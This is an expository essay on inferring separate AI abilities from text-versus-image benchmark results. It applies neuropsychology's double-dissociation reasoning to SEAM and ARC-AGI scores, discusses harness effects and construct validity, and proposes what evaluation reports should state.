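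Neuropsychologists also assume that damage removes parts of the mind without adding new ones. A model that does badly with images usually developed that way in training rather than losing an ability it once had, so it is more like a child with a developmental disorder than an adult with a brain injury. McClelland and Lupyan (2003), in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, consider inferences from developmental cases especially risky, because different problems during development can produce contrasting deficits in a single network.

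As a substitute for a lesion, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses a part that a model is known to lack. LLaVA can name objects in pictures, but unlike a person, it has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word. The researchers predict which errors LLaVA should share with patients who have lost language abilities, and test these predictions against a large set of clinical data.

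A closer equivalent is to interfere with a working model. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports doing this in ten set-ups of models that handle both text and images. In nine, the intervention impaired tasks that require spatial imagery, and impaired symbol-manipulation tasks less or not at all. The paper calls this a double dissociation, but by Teuber's definition the result on its own is a single one. Imagery tasks may be easier to disrupt, and ruling that out would take a second intervention that impaired symbol manipulation more than imagery.

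These experiments have one advantage over research on patients. Copies of a model are identical before the intervention, so the assumption that they share a structure is certainly true.

### Opposite gaps can come from one ability

Two models can show opposite gaps without providing evidence of two abilities. These are scores from SEAM, the benchmark that presents chess, chemistry, music and graph problems in two notations:

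| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.4% | 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.3% | 35.0% |

GPT-5 scored higher with text than with images, and the reverse was true for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each score is based on 3,200 questions, and even the smaller gap is about four times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But GPT-5 scored far higher than Qwen2.5-VL-7B in both formats, so a single general ability could produce all four scores if text scores rose faster than image scores as the ability increased.

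Shallice pointed out the same problem in studies of patients in 1988. Suppose two tasks depend on one system, and performance on the first withstands mild damage but collapses when damage is severe, while performance on the second declines steadily. A patient with mild damage will do better on the first task, and a patient with severe damage may do better on the second.

This explanation can't account for a crossing between patients, in which A does better than B on one task and B does better than A on the other. If more damage never helps, the less damaged patient should do at least as well on both. An evaluator should therefore compare models with each other within each format. The usual comparison, between formats within each model, can't rule out a single ability.

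### One process or two

Even a crossing can come from a single process if that process helps one task and hurts the other. Davies describes a simulation by Christopher Kello and colleagues, who trained a network on items that either followed a pattern or were exceptions to it. They then changed a single setting that controls how strongly the network's units respond to their input. At low settings the network handled new items better than exceptions, and at high settings it handled exceptions better.

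Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a stricter test that also excludes this possibility. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, set out its logic formally. Variables affect processes, and processes affect scores. In a comparison of AI models, the variable could be which model takes the test. A process is anything inside the model that can work better or worse, such as finding rules or locating cells. If p₁ and p₂ measure how well two processes work, and t₁ and t₂ are the text and image scores, there are three main possibilities:

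- One process: t₁ = g₁(p) and t₂ = g₂(p)
- Two processes, each affecting one score: t₁ = g₁(p₁) and t₂ = g₂(p₂)
- Two processes, with at least one affecting both scores: for example, t₁ = g₁(p₁, p₂) and t₂ = g₂(p₁, p₂)

Kadlec and van Rooij call the second case process pure. A comparison of two formats is not process pure if both versions of a puzzle require the solver to find the same rule.

A reversed association occurs when the two scores change in the same direction in one comparison and in opposite directions in another. The comparisons may involve different pairs of models.

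A single process, p, can't produce a reversed association if its effect on each score always has the same direction. A reversed association requires one comparison in which the text and image scores rise together and another in which they change in opposite directions. Suppose first that increasing p never lowers either score. If model A has a higher text score than model B, A must have more of p, because with the same amount or less it couldn't have scored higher. A's image score then can't be lower than B's, so the scores never change in opposite directions. Now suppose that increasing p never lowers the text score and never raises the image score. A must again have more of p, but now its image score can't be higher than B's, so the scores never rise together. The two remaining cases are the same with the direction of p reversed. A reversed association therefore requires at least two processes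 if each process affects each score in a consistent direction.

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so changing the scale, for example from percentages to log-odds, makes no difference. But it depends on each effect keeping its direction. Suppose some models differ only in how long they reason, and moderate reasoning helps with images but very long reasoning leads a model away from what the picture shows. One process could then produce a reversed association. Psychologists disagree about how serious such problems are. F. Gregory Ashby argued in 2014 that state-trace analysis, which applies this logic by plotting one score against the other, can't distinguish models with one varying parameter from models with several. Dunn, Kalish and Newell replied in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool* (2014) that it requires only nearly universal assumptions about measurement.

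### A reversed association between text and images

The SEAM results contain a reversed association. Tang and colleagues don't analyse their scores this way, but the published accuracies of four models are enough:

| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80.8% | 54.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.3% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 63.5% | 48.2% |

GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o in both formats. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 6.5 points higher than its predecessor with text but 4.6 points lower with images. All four models did better with text than with images, so looking only at the gap between each model's own two scores would not have revealed that the ranking of the two Claude models reversed.

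If we treat the two Claude models' answers as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.0 point for text and 1.2 points for images. The text difference is therefore more than six standard errors, and the image difference is nearly four. The GPT models' differences, 15.2 and 17.1 points, are each more than thirteen standard errors. Searching a table for a crossing makes it easier to find one by luck, and 21 models form 210 pairs. The chance of a difference as large as the Claude models' image gap is about 1 in 5,000 for a single pair and at most about 4% across all 210, so luck is a possible but unlikely explanation.

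A single general ability that never lowers a score therefore can't explain these results. The Claude results alone show this. The GPT results also rule out a single trade-off, such as a choice of training data that always improved text scores and lowered image scores.

The results don't identify the processes involved. Suppose, as before, that the text score is r × a and the image score is r × b, where r is the probability of solving the problem, and a and b are the probabilities of handling text and images correctly. Ignoring lucky guesses, at least three different changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet would fit:

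| Change | Solving problems (r) | Handling text (a) | Handling images (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at solving, worse with images | up 9% | same | down 15% |
| Better with text, worse with images | same | up 9% | down 8% |
| Worse at solving, better with text | down 8% | up 18% | same |

At least two of the three quantities must have changed, but the scores don't show which. In the last row, Claude 4 Sonnet handles images exactly as well as its predecessor. Because r contributes to both scores in every row, neither score measures one quantity alone.

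The results for each field make the first explanation less plausible as a general account. The crossing appeared in music and graphs. In chemistry, the two models scored almost the same with text, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 9.9 points lower than its predecessor with images. In chess, however, it scored higher than its predecessor with both images (73.4% to 65.6%) and text (79.9% to 70.6%), so if it became worse at handling images, this didn't hurt it there.

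The word "process" is also very broad. It could refer to visual perception, but also to a habit of answering image questions too quickly.

Nor do the two processes have to vary independently. Dunn and Kirsner believed that a reversed association required this, but Kadlec and van Rooij found a counter-example. In a version adapted to avoid negative numbers, a developer has a fixed training budget. Spending more on visual skills, p₁, leaves less for skill with symbols, p₂, so that p₂ = 1 − p₁². Both skills help in both formats, but visual skills matter more for images:

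| Visual skills (p₁) | Symbol skills (p₂) | Text score (p₁ + p₂) | Image score (2p₁ + p₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The scores are in arbitrary units. Both scores rise from the first row to the second, but from the second to the third, the text score falls while the image score keeps rising. This is a reversed association, even though a single decision about the budget determines both skills. A reversed association shows that the skills vary independently only if all three relations run in the same direction, so that improving one skill never worsens the other. That assumption is hard to defend for AI models, whose developers have limited budgets.

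### Other causes of opposite failures

Critics have found many ways a system without separate modules can produce a double dissociation. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines two athletes with blisters. One has practised the javelin too much, and can still put the shot but can't throw a javelin. The other has blisters from the shot put and shows the opposite pattern. Both events use almost the whole body, and the blisters are just on different parts of the hand. But if we couldn't see the athletes' bodies, we might conclude that the two events use different systems.

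A small obstacle can have the same effect on an AI model. Something about the plain-text condition evidently kept Pixtral-12B from doing arithmetic that it could do when working from its own transcriptions. Someone who compared Pixtral-12B with a model that failed only on pictures might conclude that the two had different mathematical abilities.

Chater's other example concerns back-up strategies. Someone who injures the right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't easily write on a blackboard with it. Someone who injures a leg can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. Both tasks normally use both the hand and the legs, and the opposite failures arise because the tasks have different back-ups. AI models have back-up strategies too, such as o3's use of Python on ARC puzzles. If one model has a tool for reading images and another has a tool for processing text, this difference could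 produce a double dissociation between models that are otherwise alike.

A double dissociation can also occur in a network with two distinct parts that both contribute to both tasks. David Plaut simulated a reading system in which one set of connections produced an initial estimate of a word's meaning and another refined it. Removing 20% of the first set mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing 70% of the second set impaired the reading of concrete words more. The double dissociation reflected the division between these two sets of connections, since the network had no separate module for either kind of word.

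In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) produced double dissociations without such a division. They trained one network to produce the plurals of 2,280 nouns and the past tenses of 946 verbs from their sounds. They then damaged it 1,065 times, each time starting from the intact network and removing a random 3% of its connections. Most of the damaged networks had moderate trouble with every kind of word, but some did much better with regular verbs than with irregular nouns, and others did the opposite. Juola and Plunkett conclude that a double dissociation can simply come from the extremes of a bell curve. They compare this with neurologists writing up their most unusual patients rather than typical ones.

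Part of the spread comes from the small number of irregular nouns. There were only 26, and the intact network got 20 right, so one more or one fewer correct answer changed a damaged network's relative score by five points.

*Stochastic approaches to understanding dissociations in inflectional morphology* (Plunkett and Bandelow, 2006) reports a larger experiment in which a similar network was damaged 13,720 times. Davies gives the results under a strict definition of dissociation, which required at least 95% of normal performance on one task and at most 50% on the other. Regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs impaired in 126 of the damaged networks, while only one showed the reverse. A double dissociation was therefore possible without separate mechanisms, but it was extremely rare.

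The way researchers select cases can also make the argument circular. Someone who believes in two separate modules may dismiss patients with mixed problems as impure cases and keep looking for clean ones. The clean cases then seem to confirm the theory used to choose them. An evaluator would make the same mistake by discarding every model that had trouble in both formats and presenting the rest as evidence that the formats test separate abilities.

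### Evidence without proof

Davies accepts that a double dissociation doesn't prove that there are separate modules, but denies that neuropsychologists ever needed proof. Teuber did call double dissociation "conclusive proof", but the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz later described the inference as "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that". Scientists normally infer the best explanation of their evidence, and an alternative explanation defeats that inference only if it is at least as good.

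Davies expresses this with Bayes' theorem. Let T₁ be the theory that there is one mechanism, T₂ the theory that there are two, and DD a double dissociation. Then

Pr(T₂ | DD) / Pr(T₁ | DD) = [Pr(DD | T₂) / Pr(DD | T₁)] × [Pr(T₂) / Pr(T₁)].

The ratio on the left compares the probabilities of the two theories after the evidence. It equals the ratio before the evidence, on the far right, multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is under T₂, the theory with two mechanisms, as under T₁. If a double dissociation is ten times as likely under T₂, but T₁ started out twenty times as probable, the evidence favours T₂, yet T₁ is still twice as probable afterwards.

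Davies uses Plunkett and Bandelow's simulation to estimate Pr(DD | T₁) at about 1.3 in a million, which is the chance that two of their damaged networks, picked at random, would show the two opposite patterns: 2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720). To tell whether such a small number favours two mechanisms, we would also need to know how often random damage to a network with two mechanisms produces the same result, and Davies suggests running that simulation. The estimate also assumes a random pair, whereas researchers who search thousands of cases are far more likely to find opposite patterns. The same problem affects anyone who searches a large leaderboard for two models with opposite failures.

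How often each pattern occurs also matters. Plunkett and Bandelow point out that a theory with one mechanism predicts that one of the two failures will be more common, as in their result of 126 to 1. A theory with two mechanisms doesn't have to predict this. A single model that does better with images, among hundreds that do better with text, is therefore weaker evidence for two mechanisms than two groups of similar size would be.

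Davies also argues that a double dissociation is stronger evidence when the patients have damage in different places. Experiments on an AI model's internal components could provide similar evidence. But different locations don't by themselves establish different functions. Nikankin and colleagues found that text and image versions of a task used mostly different components, but many of those components were interchangeable.

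Single dissociations are also useful under the same approach. Chater notes that even one can be a powerful constraint if a whole class of theories can't reproduce it. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B sometimes drew a box around every part of an object and still miscounted the parts. This refutes the theory that the model miscounts only when it fails to locate something, but it doesn't show that locating and counting are separate abilities.

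### Which comparisons could separate two skills

Evaluators usually compare formats by giving one model the same kind of problem as text and as images. This can show only a single dissociation, however large the gap between the scores. Adding models that all do worse with images repeats this result if the evaluator looks only at each model's own gap. Comparing the models with each other within each format can reveal a crossing, where one model scores higher than the other on text but lower on images, as with the two Claude models. A crossing rules out the explanation that scores in both formats depend on a single ability, more of which never lowers a score. But it still can't separate perception from reasoning if every problem tests the same kind of reasoning, because there is no other kind to compare.

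A double dissociation between skills requires two skills, two formats and opposite failures. Here are invented scores for four models on rule-finding and counting:

| | Rules, text | Rules, image | Counting, text | Counting, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 80% | 45% | 40% |
| Model B | 45% | 40% | 85% | 80% |
| Model C | 85% | 40% | 85% | 40% |
| Model D | 45% | 80% | 45% | 80% |

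Model A is better than Model B at finding rules in both text and images, and Model B is better at counting in both. Neither the difficulty of counting nor the difficulty of images can explain this pattern, so it would be good evidence that rule-finding and counting depend at least partly on different processes. For both skills, Model C has trouble with images and Model D has trouble with text. This would be evidence that the two formats also make different demands, which apply to both skills.

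Testing only rule-finding can't show whether a model has trouble with images in general or only with finding rules from them. An evaluator who ran only that test would see Model C fall from 85% to 40% and could call this a failure of perception. But a model that scored 85%, 40%, 85% and 80% across the same four tests would show the same fall, even though it could count well from images.

A problem like the blisters in Chater's example could still produce the pattern in Models A and B, for example if Model A always answered counting questions too briefly. Using several different counting tasks would make this less likely. The evaluator could also guard against extreme scores that arise by chance by using half of the questions to choose the models and the other half to test for opposite failures.

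Intervening on copies of one model would give still stronger evidence, because the copies start out identical. Zhang and colleagues trained the parts of a model that process images, which greatly improved its performance with pictures and in most cases changed its performance with text only slightly. That is close to half of a double dissociation. The other half would need an intervention that improved performance with text and left performance with pictures almost unchanged. To separate two skills, one intervention would have to change rule-finding in both formats without affecting counting, and another would have to do the reverse.

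## What published claims about AI abilities may conclude

Most published claims about AI abilities rest on much less evidence than this, often a single score in a single format. How well such a score supports a claim depends on what the claim is. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Someone might conclude that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

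The conclusion about the textbook is a task claim. It predicts a score, so anyone who doubts it can check by giving the system the questions. The conclusion about reasoning is a construct claim, and no single test could settle it. Human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems reveal little about either.

Salaudeen and colleagues list five kinds of validity that a claim may need. We apply them here to two claims about a model's ARC score. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge.

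| Validity | Task claim: "It can solve new ARC puzzles given as integers" | Construct claim: "It has fluid intelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Are the test puzzles typical of ARC? | Do grid puzzles cover everything fluid intelligence includes? |
| Criterion | Does the score predict results on new ARC puzzles? | Does it predict results on other accepted tests of fluid intelligence? |
| Construct | Not needed | Does the score depend on fluid intelligence, and not on practice with ARC or skill with integers? |
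| External | Does the result hold for other puzzles in the same notation? | Does it hold for pictures, words and unfamiliar material? |
| Consequential | Will people read the score as more than a puzzle score? | Will developers neglect kinds of reasoning that ARC leaves out? |

Testing models on new puzzles would answer most questions about the task claim, but each question about the construct claim needs its own study.

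### From an ARC score to fluid intelligence

ARC's designers have made a version of the construct claim. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts that an early version of o3 scored 87.5% on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models. *ARC-AGI-3* credits o1 and o3 with the first "non-zero fluid intelligence" in systems built on language models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the first two versions of ARC as having "measured passive fluid intelligence".

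The score gives fairly good support to the modest claim that o3 had some fluid intelligence rather than none. Each puzzle has its own rule, and models without extended reasoning still did badly on the puzzles in March 2026. A claim that o3 matched people would need much more evidence, because o3 received integers while people saw coloured grids. On ConceptARC, o3 matched people only when it was given integers.

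High scores have also become harder to interpret. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, perhaps for millions of puzzles. A model trained this way would rarely see a puzzle that was really new to it. ARC's designers believe this has happened with both earlier versions, whether or not developers intended it.

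A high score is also better evidence of a general ability when it comes from a model that nobody designed for the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system won the competition with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes the test as an assessment of abstract reasoning, but ARC Prize calls the competition entries purpose-built.

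### How ARC Prize and the laboratories word their results

A frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. People see the colours on a screen, but an AI agent receives 4,096 numbers per frame, each standing for a colour, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes notes that fit this description, in which Astra refers to parts of a game it is playing as 8, 10 and 14. The designers kept numbers and letters out of the games to exclude learned knowledge, but the models still receive the frames as numbers.

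ARC Prize tests models in two harnesses (the software that passes frames to a model and returns its moves). In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves its reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize and Faisal give these scores:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
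| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A model plays the same games in both harnesses, so these gaps probably have little to do with perception. GPT-6 Astra's gap was 36 points at the highest reasoning effort and 81 points at low effort, so losing earlier reasoning doesn't lower scores by a fixed amount.

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare companies' models under equal conditions, and the other score to show what a model can do with its provider's own features. It describes Astra's result as progress towards generalisation, but not as artificial general intelligence (AGI), because the games have a narrow format and fixed rules.

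*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all included ARC results in their 2025 model cards, the documents that describe a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". This task claim is accurate but omits the harness. NVIDIA (2026) is more exact, crediting a 100% score to a complete agent system and giving a baseline of 30% for Claude Opus 5, the model inside it.

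Journalists have made broader claims. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that ARC-AGI-3 tests general reasoning rather than stored knowledge. The title *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) makes the opposite error by understating the model's role. Both of Astra's scores came from the model working in a harness, and the harness for the Standard score was more restrictive.

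The comparison with people also needs care. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, but it was given numbers while the people saw colours. ARC Prize warned of a similar mismatch when it let Astra write and run code in a third harness. The human players had no such tools, so the results reflected the model and its tools together.

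### Grid puzzles and reasoning in language

Even if people and models saw the same input, grids might not cover everything we mean by fluid intelligence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) offers a test of fluid intelligence without grids. In its benchmark, ProofGrid, models write, check and complete proofs in a very simple logical notation. An easy problem would be to prove "if P, then R" from "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then R". The letters stand for nothing in particular, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore hold that the tasks require fluid intelligence.

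Compared with ProofGrid, ARC looks like a test of visuospatial abstraction, the ability to find patterns in shapes and positions. Its puzzles involve symmetry, containment and movement, and none requires the solver to follow an argument or work out what a sentence implies. A model could therefore be excellent at ARC and mediocre at reasoning in language. ProofGrid tests only part of that skill, because its notation leaves out the ambiguity of ordinary language.

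Two tests may measure different things even if their designers both say they measure fluid intelligence. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two tests measure the same thing because they share a label. The fallacy was a popular topic at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), where participants also found that they barely agreed on what "reasoning" means for AI. A table like Campbell and Fiske's could help show whether ARC and ProofGrid measure the same ability.

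ARC's designers would probably answer that they left out language on purpose. They restrict the games to what they call core knowledge, such as objects, basic geometry and simple physics. A test in words would favour whoever had read more, and language models have read far more than any person. The designers also say they aim to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which doesn't require testing every kind of reasoning. This is a good defence of the test, but it also limits what a high score can show. Models that match people on grids may still fall short of them in the kinds of reasoning the designers left out.

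### Evidence of ability and of inability

A clear success shows that a model can do a task in at least one format, provided that the format doesn't give away the answer, while a clear failure shows that the ability doesn't extend to every format. Results from one format are weak evidence that the model can do the task in every format or in none, though people often want to draw one of these conclusions.

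Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability. If the model has it, it will pass a test in any given format 60% of the time. If it lacks it, it will pass by luck 2% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to 97%:

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.97.

A failure lowers it only to 29%:

(0.5 × 0.40) / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 0.29.

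Failures in three formats would lower it to about 6% if they were independent, but by less if one obstacle could cause all three.

The input format matters when a safety evaluation is supposed to rule out an ability. In the 2025 study by Tang and colleagues, Claude 4.1 Opus did poorly on graph questions with drawings but answered nearly all of them correctly from matrices. An evaluator who used only diagrams to test whether a model could find weak points in a power network might therefore declare it harmless, even though anyone who wanted to misuse it could type in the matrix. Regulators could make the same mistake, because the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by risk, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out.

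ARC-AGI-3 is another example, although the harness changed, not the format. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes preserving the reasoning and condensing the history. The model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize now reports results from a similar set-up.

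Zeng and colleagues went further by having GPT-5.6 Sol write each game's rules as a program and test it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to the model's weights. They also reran the games that went badly and kept the better score, which explains some of the increase but couldn't explain most of it.

A finding that a model can't do something can also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% even in the less favourable harness.

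A model's text score may not predict how well it handles images, which matters when someone puts the model to a new use. A company that chose GPT-5.2 to process screenshots because of its text score might be disappointed. The 2026 study by Sun and colleagues found that the model did much worse with screenshots of Wikipedia articles than with their text, but better with screenshots of scientific articles than with their text. The company therefore couldn't subtract a fixed amount from the text score to account for images, and would have to test the model on its own documents.

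Success on benchmarks may not carry over to practical work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, similarly thinks the key unknown is how robustly Astra can model new games.

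### Three claims reworded

Salaudeen and colleagues stress that a score too weak to support a broad claim can still support a narrower one. Here are three broad claims, with versions that the evidence supports:

| Broad claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra has more fluid intelligence than most people. | With its reasoning preserved between moves, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. It received numbers, and the players saw colours. |
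| Claude 4.1 Opus can't analyse networks. | Claude 4.1 Opus answered 39.4% of multiple-choice questions about small graphs correctly from drawings and 97.4% from matrices. |
| Poor vision costs GPT-5 17 points. | GPT-5 averaged 17 points lower with visual notation than with written notation across four fields. It scored 46 points lower in music and 4 points higher in chess. |

The claim about Astra needed two changes. The new version replaces "fluid intelligence" with the number of actions in a particular set of games, and "most people" with the median of those who finished a level. It also gives the conditions on both sides, so readers can judge whether the comparison is fair.

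Claude 4.1 Opus's matrix score contradicts the broad claim that it cannot analyse networks. If the evaluator had tested the model only with drawings, the results would have shown that it did poorly with drawings, but not whether it could analyse networks.

The scores can't establish the cause given in the claim about GPT-5. To attribute the result to vision, an evaluator would need further evidence, such as an experiment like Zhang and colleagues', in which training a model to locate cells also improved its play from pictures.

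### What a report should state

Readers can check claims like these only if evaluators publish enough detail. A report that compares formats should state:

- Every format the evaluator tried, including any left out of the main results, and how the evaluator chose among them. It should also describe the harness and what the model could remember.
- How the evaluator made the images, including their size in pixels, font, colours, grid lines and labels. Publishing the image files would be better still, since a font or a row of numbers along the edge can change accuracy by tens of points.
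- How often the model could transcribe the input exactly, and how well it did on the problems it transcribed correctly.
- Which problems the model solved in both formats, in only one, or in neither, and how much its answers varied when it saw the same version again.
- How well people did in the same format, with the same tools.

Results for individual problems matter because averages can hide large differences. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 problems from text and 60 from images, so neither has a format gap. One may solve the same 60 both times. The other may solve 20 in both formats, 40 only from text, and 40 only from images, so which problems it solves depends heavily on the format.

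ARC Prize's report on Astra meets some of these standards. It gives scores and costs at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. It doesn't give how Astra scores when given images or how people score when given numbers. ARC Prize could measure the latter by having some people play with digits in place of colours.
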